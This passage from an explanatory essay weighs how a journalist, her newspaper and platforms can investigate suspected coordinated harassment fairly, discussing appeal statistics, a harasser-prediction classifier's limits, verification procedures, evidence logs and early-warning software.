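An appeal can help a suspended user even if nobody has established who complained. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. Independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so neither figure is a general error rate. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes over accounts suspended in the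 previous six months on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other services, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). If Pell lives in the EU and uses one of these services, she should check that deadline before she investigates further, because it could pass during a six-month investigation.

### Blocking likely harassers in advance

Gazia and colleagues also tried to identify harassers before they reached a target. They started with 62 accounts that the activist group Stand with Kashmir had blocked for harassment, and 62 that belonged to Kashmiri activists or sympathisers. The lead author, who had faced such harassment, read recent posts from another 67 connected accounts and judged whether an activist would probably block them. This gave 86 accounts that had been blocked or were judged likely to be, and 105 others.

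The researchers trained one model on the text of posts the accounts had written, shared or liked, and another on whom the accounts followed and who followed them. The text model had an F1 score of 0.887 and the network model 0.951. The best combination reached 0.968, which the paper's summary describes as 97% effective. After balancing the two groups, the researchers had only 172 accounts, so each test covered a few dozen. They acknowledge that such high scores are not entirely surprising with so little data.

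The comparison accounts were largely sympathetic to the activists, which is a more serious problem for critics. The model never had to distinguish harassers from civil opponents, so it may have learned to recognise a political side. Blocked accounts often used "-ji", a Hindi suffix that shows respect, and the network model did better than the text model. An Indian who politely disagreed with an activist might use the same suffix and follow the same politicians as a harasser.

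Suppose 1,000 people reply to an activist, including 20 harassers and 80 civil critics. If the filter catches 97% of the harassers but can't tell the critics apart from them, it will hide about 19 harassers and 78 critics. Four out of five people it hides would be civil critics, even if it never hid a supporter. Gazia and colleagues didn't test the model separately on civil critics, so nobody knows how close it would come to this worst case.

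The researchers never deployed the filter, partly because Twitter's new prices for data access made it too expensive to run. If someone revives the idea, it would be safer to move suspected harassers' messages to a separate folder than to block the senders. The researchers describe an earlier tool, Squadbox, that let friends screen a target's email. A friend who checked Pell's folder could pass on a resident's message about a real error in her reporting, and alert her to a threat she needed to take to the police.

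### Before a newspaper publishes

The Global Investigative Journalism Network, or GIJN, publishes a guide by Luis Assardo on investigating trolls. It tells reporters to look for coordinated posting, repetitive messages and sudden growth in hostile comments, then examine the accounts' creation dates, habits and connections. It advises them to explain their methods, avoid speculation, and include intent and attribution only "if proven". That is sound, but the warning signs in the guide can also appear in a pile-on. Pell's newspaper needs a procedure that gives the innocent explanations a fair chance:

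1. Write down the rival explanations and what each predicts before examining the accounts. If a neighbourhood grudge explains the replies, they should increase after Pell's housing stories. If one person runs the accounts, they may all go quiet together regardless of what she publishes. A reporter who makes predictions only after seeing the data can fit almost any pattern to a plot.
2. Obtain control data from the same months, using the same method. The newspaper needs other planning reporters to judge Pell's total, and control accounts to judge how alike the hostile accounts are.
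3. Have someone else repeat the analysis from the original data without knowing the first result. The reporter could mix the hostile accounts with control accounts, remove the replies to Pell, and see whether the second analyst picks out the same twelve.
4. State the findings about rising hostility, coordination and the organiser separately, with the evidence and uncertainty for each. The article might report that Pell received no more hostility than her colleagues, that twelve accounts probably had the same operator, and that the newspaper doesn't know who it was.
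5. Save the evidence, then seek comment from the suspected organiser and the account holders. The questions should be specific enough to answer. "Why did these twelve accounts stop posting on the same three dates?" gives an innocent person more to work with than "Are you running a smear campaign?"

The third step would have helped The Wire, whose retracted stories about Meta relied on a source only one reporter had met. The fifth step has limits. Someone running a fake account can ignore the questions, but so can a real person who distrusts newspapers, so silence shouldn't count for much either way. A reply might settle the matter for one account if its owner phones the newsroom and explains what Pell got wrong about a parking charge.

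The newspaper also has a conflict of interest because Pell works there. Her editor should give the investigation to somebody else, preferably outside the company, and Pell shouldn't decide which critics look suspicious.

### A log with quiet weeks in it

Pell's own records will be more useful if she adds an entry every week, even when nothing has happened. Suppose she has 15 incidents, all in five weeks of a 12-week period. If she writes nothing in the other seven weeks, a reader may think she averaged three incidents a week rather than 1.25. She should also note holidays, how often she posted and any week in which she didn't check her messages, so that nobody assumes a week was quiet when she just hadn't looked.

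A screenshot is useful but easy to forge, so she should also keep the original where she can. This means saving the complete email, including the hidden header that records its route, or keeping a letter with its envelope. GIJN recommends saving public pages in an archive such as the Wayback Machine, which creates a dated copy that Pell can't edit. She should never edit or write on an original. She should record her suspicions in a separate column of the log, where another reader can ignore them.

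An outside reader can check the log every month or so. This person should be able to tell Pell that a message is ordinary criticism, or that her total looks normal, without her seeing it as disloyal. A friend who already believes there is a plot or a colleague who thinks she is making a fuss would be a poor choice. If reading the messages upsets Pell, the outside reader can take over the log entirely. IFTAS also suggests asking targets what help they want, since they may prefer a week away from social media to an investigation.

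### Early-warning systems

The International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) and the University of Sheffield have been developing software to detect signs that online attacks on women journalists are about to get worse. ICFJ wants the software to alert people who can help. In April 2023, the project's researchers presented five of 14 escalation indicators, according to *Women journalists receive abuse "within seconds" from posting online* (2023). The article also cites research by UNESCO and ICFJ in which 20% of women journalists had experienced offline harm that they connected with online abuse.

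*Monitoring Online Abuse*, a page from Sheffield's Centre for Freedom of the Media, describes a dashboard that monitors abuse and "can predict serious danger of escalation". But *Towards an Early Warning System for Online and Offline Violence* (Maynard, 2023) described the dashboard as still under development and prediction as the ultimate aim. The team had measured abuse in large case studies, including Maria Ressa's. Measuring past abuse doesn't establish that software can predict an assault, however, and in Ressa's case the software missed a good deal of the abuse.

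A convincing test would run the system on journalists whose data was not used to build it. It would count the warnings that were followed by an escalation, the warnings that were not, and the escalations that came without a warning. The developers would need to define escalation in advance, since otherwise almost any later insult could make a warning count as correct.

Even a mediocre detection system might be worthwhile if acting on a false warning does little harm. If a preventable assault is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary phone call to a journalist, the call is justified when the probability of an assault exceeds about 0.1%. The same warning wouldn't justify suspending anybody. The warning might also come too late for Pell, because a system that looks for escalation could miss a campaign that stays at three or four rude replies a month.

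### When "coordinated" becomes an excuse

People can avoid answering their critics by calling them coordinated. A council leader who receives forty objections to a housing estate's drains might announce that a pressure group organised them, and never discuss the drains. The leader could be right about the group, and the group could still be right about the drains. If a few of the objections came from fake accounts, the leader could use those to cast doubt on the rest. Some of Taylor Swift's sincere critics felt that news coverage had dismissed them as bots in much the same way.

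The accusation is also hard to disprove, since a critic would have to show that nobody had asked him to write. Powerful people can make it more easily than Pell can. A large company can hire analysts to search for coordination among its opponents. Dense groups of accounts turn up almost everywhere, so the analysts will probably find one. These are strong reasons to demand good evidence before making the accusation publicly. Meta accepted part of this concern in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), where it said it wanted to stop mass harassment without penalising legitimate communication.

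The opposing argument is that targets may leave the platform before anybody has proof. Of the six Kashmiri activists, only one still had an active account when Gazia and colleagues published, and that person had not posted about Kashmir for three years. Six people are a small sample, and some also feared the Indian government, so the online abuse may not have been the only cause. Still, a rule that protects people only after they identify an organiser would have done little to help them. IFTAS lists waiting too long among moderators' common mistakes, along with judging each post separately instead of looking at the pattern.

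Each argument is right about some actions but not others. Pell can filter her replies without claiming that anyone is fake, and the platform can review her suspension without deciding who reported her. Neither step justifies telling readers that her critics are coordinated. If they say she got the number of affordable homes wrong, she should check it, even if she is sure that one man wrote all the complaints.

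The conflict is harder to avoid when the platform considers suspending accounts, because protecting Pell could mean silencing real residents. A fast and reliable appeal would help, since a resident who gets his account back the next day loses much less than one who waits months. If that cut C_false in the earlier example from 20 to 5, the threshold for suspension would fall from 80% to 50%, and the platform could act sooner with less harm to each person it misjudged.
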